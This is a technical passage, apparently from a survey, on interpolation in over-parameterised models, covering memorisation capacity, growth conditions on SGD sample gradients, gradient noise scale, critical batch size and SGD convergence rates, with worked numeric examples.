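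Full rank also explains why the minimisers of over-parameterised models form a surface. Around a fit where J has full row rank, we can choose p − n·k of the parameters freely and solve the equations for the rest. In the model that predicts w_1·w_2·x, the fits form the curve w_1·w_2 = 1. Because this curve bends, the loss is not convex near it. For example, (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) predicts 1.56 instead of 1. If the loss were convex, the midpoint would fit too. The same problem arises for two fits as close together as we like. Liu and colleagues conclude that convexity is unsuitable for analysing over-parameterised networks even close to a minimum, and they propose the PL inequality instead.

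### How few parameters can fit a dataset

The rank argument concerns the stationary points in a region. Theorems about memorisation address only a weaker requirement, that some setting of the parameters fits the data, whether or not training can find it.

Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023) show in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* that if the Jacobian J of the outputs with respect to the hidden layer's incoming weights has full row rank at a single point, a network of twice the width can fit the data. Place two copies of the hidden layer side by side, with slightly different incoming weights, and take the difference of their outputs divided by the size of the shift. The result is close to J times the direction of the shift, and because J has full row rank, that product can be any target vector. A further argument removes the remaining error. A network with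 d input features and an even number m of hidden units can fit any real targets on almost all sets of n inputs if m·d ≥ 2n. If m(d + 2) < n and the activation is smooth, there are always some targets it cannot fit. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, 200 hidden units are enough and 98 are too few.

Adding layers did not at first reduce the number of parameters needed to fit n training examples. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) showed that a three-layer network can fit them with only about √n hidden units (ReLU is the activation that replaces negative values with zero), but two neighbouring layers of √n units each have about n connections between them, and each connection is a parameter.

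For class labels the count can drop much further. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, build a network only 12 units wide that fits n labelled points with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The points must lie at least some fixed distance apart. Their construction works like a lookup table:

1. The first layers map every input to a number on a line, with gaps of at least 2 between neighbours.
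2. The next layers divide the line into roughly √n intervals. For each interval, the network stores one long integer whose binary digits list the positions of the points in it, and another that lists their labels.
3. The last layers unpack the digits one point at a time, compare each stored position with the input, and output the label that matches.

The saving in parameters comes from extremely precise weights. For a million examples, some of the integers stored in the weights are thousands of binary digits long. A million yes-or-no labels can be assigned in 2^1,000,000 ways, so a network with 32-bit weights needs at least 31,250 of them to be able to fit every assignment. Vardi and colleagues prove that networks with far fewer parameters than examples cannot avoid such long weights.

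Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend the construction to other combinations of width and depth. They show that, for typical spacings between the points, the product of width and depth must be about √n, up to constants and logarithms. A narrow network of √n layers then has about √n parameters, while a network of fixed depth needs about n, as in Yun and colleagues' result.

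The rank argument does not cover models with p below n·k, because their tangent kernel has a zero eigenvalue at every w. Liu and colleagues point out that one can then choose targets for which the gradient at w is zero but the errors are not. A lookup-table network does satisfy minimiser interpolation, since one setting of its weights gives exactly zero loss, but the theorem does not show that SGD reaches that setting. Changing the last binary digit of an integer stored in those weights can change a label, and ordinary 32-bit training cannot represent such weights.

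These results are consistent with Sard's theorem because labels are a finite set of values, and a thin surface can pass through all of them. For real-valued targets, the method of Vardi and colleagues gives an approximation and needs more parameters as the tolerance shrinks. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) similarly notes that a classifier can avoid the counting limit if it only needs to get the sign of each answer right by a tiny margin.

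The same contrast appears in transformers. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that about √n parameters can store one label for each of n sequences. Sequence length hardly affects this count, because the same weights process every token and a single attention layer that averages the tokens is enough to tell the sequences apart. Storing a label for every token, in sequences of length T, raises the count to about √(nT).

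When the targets are real numbers, the number of equations matters again. Alcalde and colleagues construct transformers that reproduce output sequences exactly, using a number of parameters proportional to the total number of values in the outputs, however long the inputs are. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, require the model to match a full probability distribution over the next token after each context. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each distribution has V − 1 free numbers, so a model with p parameters can match arbitrary distributions for at most p/(V − 1) contexts. For a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 20,000 contexts. One-layer transformers reach this limit up to a constant factor.

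| Result | Model | Targets | Parameters, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madden and Thrampoulidis | two-layer network | n real numbers | n |
| Vardi and colleagues | narrow, deep ReLU network | n class labels, separated inputs | √n |
| Kajitsuka and Sato | transformer | one class label for each of n sequences | √n |
| Alcalde and colleagues | transformer | M output vectors with d entries | M·d |
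| Madden and colleagues | one-layer transformer | n distributions over V tokens | n·V |

All of these statements concern what some setting of the weights can do. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured what a transformer can learn through training. They generated between 45 and 49,920 random facts, each a triple of subject, relation and object, and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that learned to give every object correctly. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The minimum width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Earlier experiments, which estimated that models store two to four bits per parameter, had suggested that the number of facts grows linearly with the number of parameters.

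This may not show that tiny models can interpolate, for two reasons. First, the logarithm describes the model's width, but its embedding table has one row for every entity and relation, so the table grew with the dataset. Second, the test measured accuracy, and a model can rank the right object first for every fact while each sample's loss and gradient are still well above zero.

### Targets that no model can fit

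All the results so far assume that the targets are consistent. If two examples have the same input but different targets, no model can fit both, because a model gives the same output for the same input. This happens in the one-feature regression, where both inputs are 1. A network with a billion parameters that receives only this feature has the same loss gap of ½ as the one-parameter model. The two examples contribute identical rows to J at every w, so J never has full row rank. In general, the training loss under squared error cannot fall below half the average squared distance between each target and the mean target for its input.

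Such conflicts occur in standard datasets. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), 5,836 images in the ImageNet training set belong to groups of two to four pixel-identical images, and most of these groups contain images with different class labels. Image classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. For two identical images with different labels, the best prediction gives each label a probability of one half, so each image has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If all 5,836 images were in such pairs, the average loss over the roughly 1.28 million training images could not fall below about 0.003. This lower bound is small, but the sample gradients of the conflicting images do not vanish at the minimum.

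Text contains conflicts because the same context can have different continuations. Madden and colleagues give the example of "I like", which may continue with "dogs" or "cats". The first token of a document is a more extreme case because it has no context, so a model must give the same prediction for every document. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the next-token frequencies in the training text, which measures how varied the continuations are. In Madden and colleagues' experiments, transformers close to the minimum size could train down to this loss. Such a model has memorised the corpus perfectly, but the gradients from individual documents would still move its predictions in different directions. The conflict would vanish if each distinct context counted as one example, with its observed frequencies as the target, but SGD samples documents rather than distinct contexts.

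Two training examples can also conflict because the model ignores the difference between their inputs. A transformer without information about word order gives the same output for "the dog chased the cat and" and "the cat chased the dog and", since both contain the same words and end in the same token. Kajitsuka and Sato therefore have to assume that such inputs have the same label.

Inputs that are close together can still be fitted, but the fit may need much larger weights, and λ shrinks. If the second input in the two-feature regression changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1) and the targets stay at 1 and 3, the exact fit moves from (1, 2) to (1, 20) and λ falls from 0.38 to about 0.005. This is why the small networks of Vardi and colleagues need separated points. Kajitsuka and Sato cite a 1997 theorem of Sontag showing that, without separation, fitting arbitrary labels on any n distinct points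 requires at least (n − 1)/2 parameters.

### Data that a small model can fit

In the opposite case, the data suit the model. Suppose that a linear model with two parameters w° generated a million targets without noise. A model of the same kind then fits them all at w°. The Jacobian has a million rows and rank 2, so the argument from independent rows does not apply. But the errors are r = J(w − w°), so a zero gradient means JᵀJ(w − w°) = 0. If the two features are not proportional to each other, it follows that w = w°. Stationary-point interpolation therefore holds, and so does the PL inequality, with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of K in place of λ. The consistent linear systems of Strohmer and Vershynin are of this kind.

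A network trained on the noiseless outputs of another network with the same architecture can also reach zero loss, because the other network's weights are a solution. Minimiser interpolation therefore holds by construction at any size. The stationary-point version does not follow, because the errors no longer have the simple linear form and the loss may have stationary points that are not global minima.

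Milder kinds of structure help too. When Basareh and colleagues replaced random facts with data in which some facts followed from others, for example because a relation was symmetric, narrower transformers could learn them all. Real data probably lie somewhere between random labels and targets that a small model could have produced, so it is hard to predict from the parameter count alone whether a given model will fit them.

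A model with fewer parameters than examples generally can't interpolate noisy targets. If independent noise of variance s² is added to targets that a linear regression with p independent features could otherwise fit exactly, the expected minimum training loss on n > p examples is ½s²(1 − p/n). With 1,000 examples and s = 0.1, this is 0.0050 for two parameters and 0.0025 for 500, and it reaches zero only when there are as many parameters as examples. The rule of thumb that interpolation requires at least as many parameters as examples is therefore right for noisy real-valued targets and a single output, but in general having more parameters than examples is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpolation.

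## How sample gradients shrink on the way to a shared minimum

Interpolation restricts the sample gradients only at minimisers or stationary points of the full loss. Training spends nearly all its time at other points, where the sample gradients are nonzero and differ from one another. A proof that SGD converges quickly therefore needs a bound on the sample gradients at every w, which the growth conditions provide.

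### Strong and weak growth

The strong growth condition holds with constant ρ if, for every w,

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖∇f(w)‖².

The constant ρ cannot be below 1, because the average squared length of the sample gradients is at least the squared length of their average. Subtracting ‖∇f(w)‖² from both sides of the condition shows that the variance of a random sample gradient is at most (ρ − 1)‖∇f(w)‖². The noise therefore shrinks with the full gradient, and some papers call it multiplicative noise. Schmidt and Le Roux's condition, which limits the length of the longest sample gradient to B times that of the full gradient, implies this one with ρ = B².

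Vaswani and colleagues proposed a weaker version with the excess loss on the right. The weak growth condition is

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2ρL · (f(w) − f*),

where L is the smoothness constant of the full loss. Since the squared gradient of an L-smooth loss is at most 2L times its excess loss, strong growth implies weak growth with the same ρ.

At a stationary point of the full loss, the right side of the strong condition is zero, so every sample gradient is zero. This property is called stationary-point interpolation. The right side of the weak condition is zero only at minimisers, so the weak condition guarantees zero sample gradients only at those points, which is called mixed interpolation.

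Neither condition guarantees that the model fits the data. The earlier pair of losses, 2w²/(1 + w²) and 1/(1 + w²), has sample gradients 4w/(1 + w²)² and −2w/(1 + w²)², which average to w/(1 + w²)². The average squared sample gradient is therefore exactly 10 times the squared full gradient at every w, so strong growth holds with ρ = 10. Yet at w = 0, where the full loss is smallest, the second loss is at its maximum.

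Conversely, the pair ½w² and ½w²(w − 3)² satisfies only the weak condition between 0 and 3. At w = 2.5 the sample gradients are +2.5 and −2.5, which average to zero, so no finite ρ satisfies the strong condition. The weak condition holds with ρ = 9/5, because the curvature on this interval is at most 5 for the full loss and 9 for the second sample loss. At w = 2.5 it limits the average squared gradient to about 35, and the actual value is 6.25.

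### Deriving both conditions from interpolation

For smooth sample losses, the weak condition follows from minimiser interpolation and the earlier gradient bound, by which ‖∇f_i(w)‖² is at most 2L_i times the excess loss of example i. Under minimiser interpolation every f_i reaches its own minimum f_i* at w*, so the average of these excess losses is f(w) − f*. Replacing each L_i by L_max gives

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2L_max · (f(w) − f*),

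which is weak growth with ρ = L_max/L. Vaswani and colleagues proved this for convex losses, and Mishkin removed the convexity assumption. If the sample losses are convex, the constant is at most n, because the full loss is at least 1/n times as steep as its steepest term.

The strong condition needs a lower limit on the full gradient, which the PL inequality provides: f(w) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2μ). Inserting this into the last bound gives

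(1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ (L_max/μ) · ‖∇f(w)‖².

Strong growth therefore holds with ρ at most L_max/μ. The same is true for μ-strongly convex full losses.

The constant L_max/μ compares the largest curvature of any single example's loss with the smallest nonzero curvature of the average loss, and it can be very large. In over-parameterised linear regression, μ is λ/n, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel K. With a million inputs of length 1 and λ = 0.01, L_max/μ is 100 million. It is this large partly because λ is divided by n and partly because near-duplicate inputs make λ small.

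### Exact constants for small problems

The bound L_max/μ may be far above the smallest valid ρ. Let R(w) be the average squared sample gradient at w divided by the squared full gradient at w. The smallest valid ρ is the supremum of R over all w.

Hermant, Renaud and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient correlation is a key ingredient to accelerate SGD with momentum*, express R through the agreement between sample gradients. Let γ(w) be the sum of the inner products ⟨∇f_i(w), ∇f_j(w)⟩ over all pairs i < j, divided by the sum of the squared lengths ‖∇f_i(w)‖². Expanding the squared length of the full gradient gives

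R(w) = n / (1 + 2γ(w)).

If all sample gradients are equal, γ is (n − 1)/2 and R is 1. If they are orthogonal, γ is 0 and R is n. As γ approaches −½, the gradients cancel and R grows without limit.

In the earlier two-feature regression, the sample gradients at (0, 0) are (−1, 0) and (−3, −3). Their inner product is 3 and their squared lengths add up to 19, so γ is 3/19 and R is 2/(1 + 6/19) = 1.52. Other parameter settings are worse. For errors r_1 and r_2,

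R = 2(r_1² + 2r_2²) / (r_1² + 2r_2² + 2r_1r_2).

This is largest when r_1 = −√2 · r_2, which gives ρ = 4 + 2√2, or about 6.83. The bound L_max/μ is 10.5.

Full gradient descent with small steps from (0, 0) passes through that worst case. R starts at 1.52, rises to 6.83 and settles near 6.7, because the errors left late in training are the ones the full gradient corrects most slowly. So R can rise during training even though the model interpolates the data.

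For any two linearly independent inputs, the exact constant is 2/(1 − |cos θ|), where θ is the angle between them. Their lengths do not matter, although they have a large effect on L_max/μ:

| Inputs | Weak constant L_max/L | Exact strong constant ρ | Bound L_max/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.53 | 6.83 | 10.5 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) | 1.01 | 403 | 405 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 0.01) | 2 | 2 | 20,000 |

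In the middle row the inputs are almost parallel, and the bound is nearly exact. The last row is an instance of an example by Hermant and colleagues, in which two quadratic losses depend on separate coordinates and differ greatly in steepness. The bound grows with this difference, but ρ stays at 2.

With n linearly independent inputs, the worst-case constant ρ equals n divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of cosines between the inputs. That matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues average 1 and the smallest is at most 1. Therefore ρ is at least n in every linear regression that can fit arbitrary targets.

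A small model with consistent targets can have a much smaller constant. Suppose a linear model with d parameters generated the targets without noise, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. As the number of examples grows, R approaches d + 2 at every w except the solution. For two parameters, the constant is about 4 whether there are a hundred thousand examples or a billion.

Vaswani and colleagues also found a case that does not need the PL inequality. The squared hinge loss on example i is h_i², where h_i = max(0, 1 − y_i⟨x_i, w⟩) is the shortfall. It penalises a linear classifier for each example it gets wrong, or gets right with y_i⟨x_i, w⟩ below 1. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and some unit vector u separates the classes with margin τ, so that y_i⟨x_i, u⟩ ≥ τ for every i.

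1. The gradient of example i is −2h_i·y_i·x_i, with squared length 4h_i².
2. Every such gradient has a component of at least 2τh_i in the direction −u. These components cannot cancel, so the full gradient is at least 2τ times the average shortfall.
3. The shortfalls are non-negative, so their squared average is at least 1/n times the average of their squares.

Together these steps give ρ = n/τ². If the dataset consists of c distinct, equally frequent points, the constant is c/τ².

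Vaswani and colleagues ran synthetic experiments on 8,000 separable points, where a margin τ of 0.1 would give a strong growth constant ρ of 800,000. They instead set ρ = 1/τ, or 10 at that margin, and accelerated SGD was stable and fast. On two real datasets, they searched for the best value and chose 1 for CovType and 0.1 for Protein. A strong growth constant cannot be 0.1, so these values are better read as step-size settings than as measurements of ρ.

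### Larger batches

Averaging over a batch brings the constant closer to 1. For m examples drawn independently with replacement, the expected squared length of the mini-batch gradient is

(1/m) · (1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² + ((m − 1)/m) · ‖∇f(w)‖².

This is the earlier expansion of a batch gradient's squared length, taken at a general w instead of at the minimum. If strong growth holds with ρ for single examples, it therefore holds for batches with

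ρ_m = 1 + (ρ − 1)/m.

A constant ρ of 1,000 falls to about 101 with a batch of 10, 11 with a batch of 100 and 2 with a batch of 1,000. In the weak condition, L_max/L replaces ρ in the same formula. Gupta, Siegel and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Nesterov acceleration despite very noisy gradients*, state the rule in terms of noise, where averaging m independent estimates divides the maximum allowed ratio of variance to squared gradient by m.

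When all examples in the batch are different, Hermant and colleagues' formula amounts to multiplying (ρ − 1)/m by (n − m)/(n − 1), the same correction as for the noise at the minimum.

### Adding a constant

If the model cannot fit every example, the sample gradients do not vanish at the minimum and both growth conditions fail. A common repair is to add a constant:

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖∇f(w)‖² + σ_a².

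At a minimiser of the full loss, the first term on the right is zero, so σ_a² must be at least the gradient noise σ² there. Many papers write σ² for both.

This relaxed form no longer implies any kind of interpolation. For the one-feature regression with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)², the average squared sample gradient is (w − 2)² + 1, and the squared full gradient is (w − 2)². The relaxed condition therefore holds with σ_a² = 1 and ρ = 1, the smallest possible ρ, although no w fits both examples.

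The constant is easy to obtain from the loss gap Δ. Without interpolation, the average excess of the sample losses over their own minima is f(w) − f* + Δ. The earlier derivation then gives, for a full loss that satisfies the PL inequality,

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ (L_max/μ) · ‖∇f(w)‖² + 2L_max · Δ.

A small loss gap therefore means a small added constant, which sets a floor on the loss guarantee. *Nesterov acceleration in benignly non-convex landscapes* (2024) gives this floor as σ_a²/(2μ) for gradient steps of size 1/L when the noise is purely additive, and argues that purely multiplicative noise is much more realistic for over-parameterised models.

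Other relaxations let the noise depend on distance instead of on the gradient. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured gradient variance in OLMo2 language models at random displacements from their initial weights, without training them. The variance grew with distance, and the fitted noise floor was higher for larger models. This floor applies near the initial weights, so it does not estimate the noise at a minimum.

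### Measurements along training runs

For neural networks, strong growth cannot hold everywhere if the full loss has a stationary point where the sample gradients are nonzero, and even very wide networks can have such points. Gupta and colleagues accept this limitation and consider multiplicative noise well motivated near global minimisers, but not at stationary points in general. Newer theory still assumes strong growth. Yu, Chen and Feng (2026), in *SHANG++*, call it "a noise model, not a consequence of unbiasedness". They report that their momentum method kept its accuracy on the image classifier ResNet-34 within one percentage point at noise levels of up to 0.5, which by their definition corresponds to ρ = 1.25. They chose those levels for the test, so the levels don't show how large ρ is in ordinary training.

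Hermant and colleagues measured the correlation γ along training paths, because their theory predicts that momentum helps SGD more when γ is high. They began with linear regressions of 100 examples and 1,000 features. When the inputs were spread evenly over a sphere, γ was low and plain SGD beat the momentum method. When the inputs were drawn from ten clusters, γ was higher and the momentum method did better. Clustering makes the inputs more nearly parallel, which tends to raise the worst-case ρ, so here the worst case was a poor guide to the γ measured during training.

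They then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a fully connected network on random points on a sphere, both with batches of 64. In both runs the values of γ were high, unlike in the linear case, and momentum beat plain SGD. Convolutional networks trained for three passes through the handwriting dataset MNIST and three similar datasets also had high values, while logistic regression on CIFAR-10 images had small positive ones. By the formula for R, any positive γ means that R is below the number of training examples.

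*Continuized Nesterov Acceleration for Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) cites these experiments as showing that strong growth holds along the training paths of some networks. This result is weak without a value for ρ, because R stays finite along any finite path that avoids stationary points of the full loss. On CIFAR-10, γ also fell as the network converged, so R was rising.

The experiment most relevant to models that do not interpolate used 200 house prices from Boston and 13 explanatory variables. Some values of γ were very large, but others were close to −½, where R has no upper limit.

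Research on batch sizes provides a second set of measurements. The gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the variance of the sample gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient, so it equals R(w) − 1. It can be estimated without computing every sample gradient. The expected squared length of the gradient of a batch of size m is ‖∇f‖² + V/m, where V is the variance, so measurements at two batch sizes give two equations that can be solved for ‖∇f‖² and V. If the average squared lengths are 1.1 for batches of 32 and 0.35 for batches of 128, then V is 32, ‖∇f‖² is 0.1 and R is 321. When several processors each compute the gradient of a small batch and then average them, both squared lengths can be measured with almost no extra computation.

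Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, used this method in 433 training runs:

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Largest noise scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 11 to 179 million | CIFAR-10, 200 passes | tens of thousands of images |
| GPT-style language model | 22 million to 1 billion | 20 billion tokens of web text | about a million tokens |
| Diffusion transformer, which generates images | 11 to 169 million | 51 million ImageNet images, counting repeats | hundreds of images |

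The noise scale in the language-model row depends on what counts as one example. If each 1,000-token document counted as one example, a noise scale of a million tokens would be about 1,000 documents.

The noise scale rose during training, and models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same training loss. The larger models reached higher values mainly because they reached lower losses. In the language-model runs, multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten, so a measured R depends on the training run as well as the model and its data.

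CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an R of 10,000 corresponds to γ = 2 and an R of 50,000 to γ = 0. The largest possible γ is about 25,000, so the sample gradients were close to orthogonal on average late in these runs. This fits the fall in γ that Hermant and colleagues saw.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the noise scale at checkpoints of two language models, OLMo 1B and 7B. The batch size above which the loss got worse levelled off at around 4,096 documents, and the noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller. A small R therefore does not mean that larger batches are useless.

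A rising R alone does not show whether a model interpolates. In the one-feature regression, which cannot interpolate, R is 1 + 1/(w − 2)². It reaches 101 at a distance of 0.1 from the minimum and 10,001 at 0.01. In the two-feature regression, which can, R also rises but never exceeds 6.83. If training stops early, R could look the same in both cases.

The two parts of the ratio are more informative separately. Under interpolation, the average squared sample gradient and the squared full gradient both go to zero as training approaches the minimum. Without interpolation, the average squared sample gradient levels off at σ² while the full gradient continues to shrink. Aach and colleagues published the variance and the squared full gradient separately for every run, so this can be checked for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The language models trained on 20 billion tokens from a 100-billion-token collection,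 so most of the text was new to them and they had little chance to fit each example exactly.

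## Constant step sizes, batch size and stability

The growth conditions bound the size of the sample gradients in terms of the excess loss, so the random part of an SGD step shrinks as the loss falls. This removes the classical reason for decreasing the step size. Ma and colleagues derived SGD's convergence rate in this setting, which shows how much a larger batch can help.

### A constant step that converges exponentially

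Suppose that the sample losses are convex and non-negative with smoothness constants of at most L_max, and that the full loss is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex. Suppose also that one point w* brings every sample loss to zero. SGD draws m examples independently at each step and moves against their average gradient g with a constant step size α. The proof expands the squared distance to w* as before, now with a batch:

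E‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2α⟨∇f(w), w − w*⟩ + α² · E‖g‖².

1. Strong convexity gives a lower limit on the progress: ⟨∇f(w), w − w*⟩ ≥ f(w) + ½μ‖w − w*‖².
2. The batch formula from the previous section splits E‖g‖² into the average squared sample gradient and the squared full gradient. Smoothness limits these to 2L_max · f(w) and 2L · f(w), so E‖g‖² ≤ 2f(w) · (L_max + (m − 1)L)/m.
3. Inserting both into the first line gives

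E‖w_new − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αμ) · ‖w − w*‖² − 2α · f(w) · [1 − α(L_max + (m − 1)L)/m].

The term in square brackets is non-negative when α ≤ m/(L_max + (m − 1)L). With α equal to this bound, each step multiplies the expected squared distance to w* by at most 1 − αμ, and the expected loss after k steps is at most ½L(1 − αμ)^k · ‖w_0 − w*‖².

Step 2 uses interpolation. Without it, the bound on the average squared sample gradient would include the loss gap Δ, and each update could add as much as 2α²L_max · Δ/m to the squared distance, however close w was to the minimum.

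Under interpolation, SGD therefore matches variance reduction without the extra bookkeeping. In Ma and colleagues' comparison at batch size one, SGD needs on the order of L_max/μ steps, while the variance reduction methods SVRG and SAGA need on the order of n + L_max/μ. With n = 1,000,000 examples and L_max/μ = 10,000, SGD needs on the order of 10,000 steps and the other two need about a million.

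### The critical batch size

A larger batch allows a larger step, but only up to a point. Compared with a batch of one, a batch of m cuts the number of steps by a factor of about

m · L_max / (L_max + (m − 1)L).

While (m − 1)L is small compared with L_max, this factor is close to m, so doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Once (m − 1)L is much larger than L_max, the factor levels off at L_max/L. The two terms in the denominator are equal at the critical batch size,

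m* = L_max/L + 1.

The table uses L_max = 100 and L = 5, so m* = 21, with μ = 0.01 and a million training examples. It gives the counts the bound requires to reduce the squared distance by a factor of a million.

| Batch size | Step size | Speed-up | Steps | Sample gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 138,000 | 138,000 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 4.2 | 33,000 | 166,000 |
| 21 | 0.105 | 10.5 | 13,200 | 276,000 |
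| 100 | 0.168 | 16.8 | 8,200 | 822,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.196 | 19.6 | 7,000 | 7 million |
| all | 0.200 | 20 | 6,900 | 6.9 billion |

Compared with a batch of one, no batch size reduces the number of steps by more than a factor of 20. A batch of 21 reduces it by a factor of about 10 but needs twice the total computation. Full gradient descent needs 50,000 times the total computation of a batch of one.

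The ratio L_max/L is also the weak growth constant from the previous section, and it depends on how much the examples overlap. In a linear regression whose inputs have equal length and are nearly parallel, L is close to L_max and m* is about 2, because a second example adds almost nothing to the first. If the inputs are orthogonal instead, L is L_max/n and m* is n + 1, so larger batches keep helping until they contain the whole dataset.

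For linear models with squared loss, Ma and colleagues obtained sharper results by treating each direction of curvature separately. The critical batch size stays at about L_max/L + 1 when μ is small, but a batch of 21 in the example now cuts the number of steps by a factor of 21, and the maximum speed-up rises from 20 to 4L_max/L = 80. Full gradient descent gains a factor of two because it can take steps of nearly 2/L on a quadratic loss, and another factor of two because each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − αμ)² instead of 1 − αμ. They also prove that a batch of one needs the fewest sample gradients to reach a given accuracy, and that batches up to m* need only slightly more.

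They tested these predictions on kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. It has one weight per training example, so it can fit distinct examples exactly, and its loss is quadratic, so L_max and L can be computed directly. They used 10,000 examples each from MNIST and two speech datasets, TIMIT and HINT-S, and set the step size with the formula for the quadratic case.

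- SGD with batch size m* reached the same training error as full gradient descent within four times as many steps, as predicted.
- Batches larger than m* but still far smaller than the dataset converged almost exactly like full gradient descent.
- For a fixed number of passes through the data, a batch of one gave the lowest error, m* came close, and much larger batches did far worse.
- Doubling the step size consistently made training diverge.

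A repeat of the comparison on HINT-S used two kernels, one of which approached an exact fit much more slowly than the other. The relative efficiency of the batch sizes was nearly the same for both. So in these tests the formula predicted how batch sizes compare even where training time would be hard to predict.

The theorem's assumptions hold for kernel regression but not for neural networks. Ma and colleagues nevertheless connect their result to the linear scaling rule, the practice of increasing the step size in proportion to the batch size m. The usual argument from gradient variance suggests a factor of √m instead. Their analysis gives a factor of m below the critical batch size, provided that warm-up has already brought the network close to an interpolating minimum, which they assume without testing.

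### The last iterate and the unlucky run

An exponential rate is of little use if μ is tiny, as it is in a regression with near-duplicate inputs. For losses that are only convex, the natural target is the 1/k rate of full gradient descent. Vaswani and colleagues prove this rate for SGD with a constant step size under weak growth, but for the average of all the parameter settings SGD passes through, whereas practitioners normally keep the last one.

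Under interpolation, a step with α below 2/L_max never increases the distance to w*, but it can raise the full loss because it follows the gradient of only one example. This makes the loss at the last step harder to bound. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, prove that after k steps the expected excess loss is at most of order k^−(1 − αL_max/2), up to logarithmic factors. This is close to 1/k for small steps, but only 1/√k for α = 1/L_max. That step size matters because on squared loss it can move the weights straight to the nearest exact fit of the current example, as the Kaczmarz method does. Learning a series of regression tasks one after another, each to completion, also amounts to taking such steps, so a bound for the last step limits how much the model forgets of the earlier tasks. Attia and colleagues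 extend their result to sampling without replacement, which is closer to the usual practice of shuffling the data.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) closed most of the gap by proving a rate of 1/k, up to a factor of log³ k, for every constant step size below 2/L_max. The proof compares a training run with a copy that skips a block of h steps and then uses the same examples. The examples are independent, so the copy has the same distribution as the original run h steps earlier. The copy also stays close to the original, because a gradient step on a shared convex example never moves two points farther apart. Comparing them for h = 1, 2, 4 and so on takes only about log k comparisons, whereas earlier proofs used far more and gave bounds weaker by powers of k.

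The constant in the theorem is large. For α = 1/L_max the bound is 1056 · L_max · ‖w_0 − w*‖² · log³(ek)/k, and it takes more than ten million steps for this to fall below the trivial upper bound on the starting loss, ½L_max · ‖w_0 − w*‖². For squared loss the logarithms disappear. It is not known whether they are necessary in general.

All these bounds concern the expected loss, an average over all the random choices that SGD could make. Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026), in *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, ask what holds for a single run. For convex sample losses and α = 1/L_max, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the averaged parameters have an excess loss of at most

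(1 + (4/3) · ln(1/δ)) · L_max · ‖w_0 − w*‖²/k.

The factor in front is 10.2 for a failure probability δ of one in a thousand and 19.4 for one in a million. Markov's inequality, the standard way to turn an expected value into a high-probability guarantee, would give 500 and 500,000. The improvement comes from interpolation, which keeps w within its initial distance of w* however unlucky the draw of mini-batches.

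The result is less favourable under strong convexity. Consider 100 examples, of which 99 have zero loss everywhere and one has the loss ½w². With a step size of 1, the loss in an SGD run stays constant until that one example is drawn, then drops to zero. The expected loss falls by exactly 1% per step, but 37% of runs still have their initial loss after 100 steps, as does about one run in 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Galli and colleagues use such events, in which every sampled gradient is zero, to prove a lower bound for any choice of step sizes. The bound implies that no guarantee can both decay exponentially in the number of steps k and grow only logarithmically in 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability.

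Their matching upper bound is a family with a parameter p between 0 and 1. For α = 1/L_max it equals ½L_max · ‖w_0 − w*‖² · r^p, where r = (1 − μ/L_max)^k/δ. If r is below 1, the smallest bound is at p = 1, which Markov's inequality already gives. If r is above 1, the bound exceeds the trivial limit on the starting loss. So at this step size, only the lower bound is new for strongly convex losses.

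### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks need a version without convexity. Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018), in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, replace it with the PL inequality and keep interpolation. The argument now follows the loss instead of the distance. For a batch of one, smoothness of the full loss gives

E f(w_new) ≤ f(w) − α‖∇f(w)‖² + ½Lα² · E‖∇f_i(w)‖².

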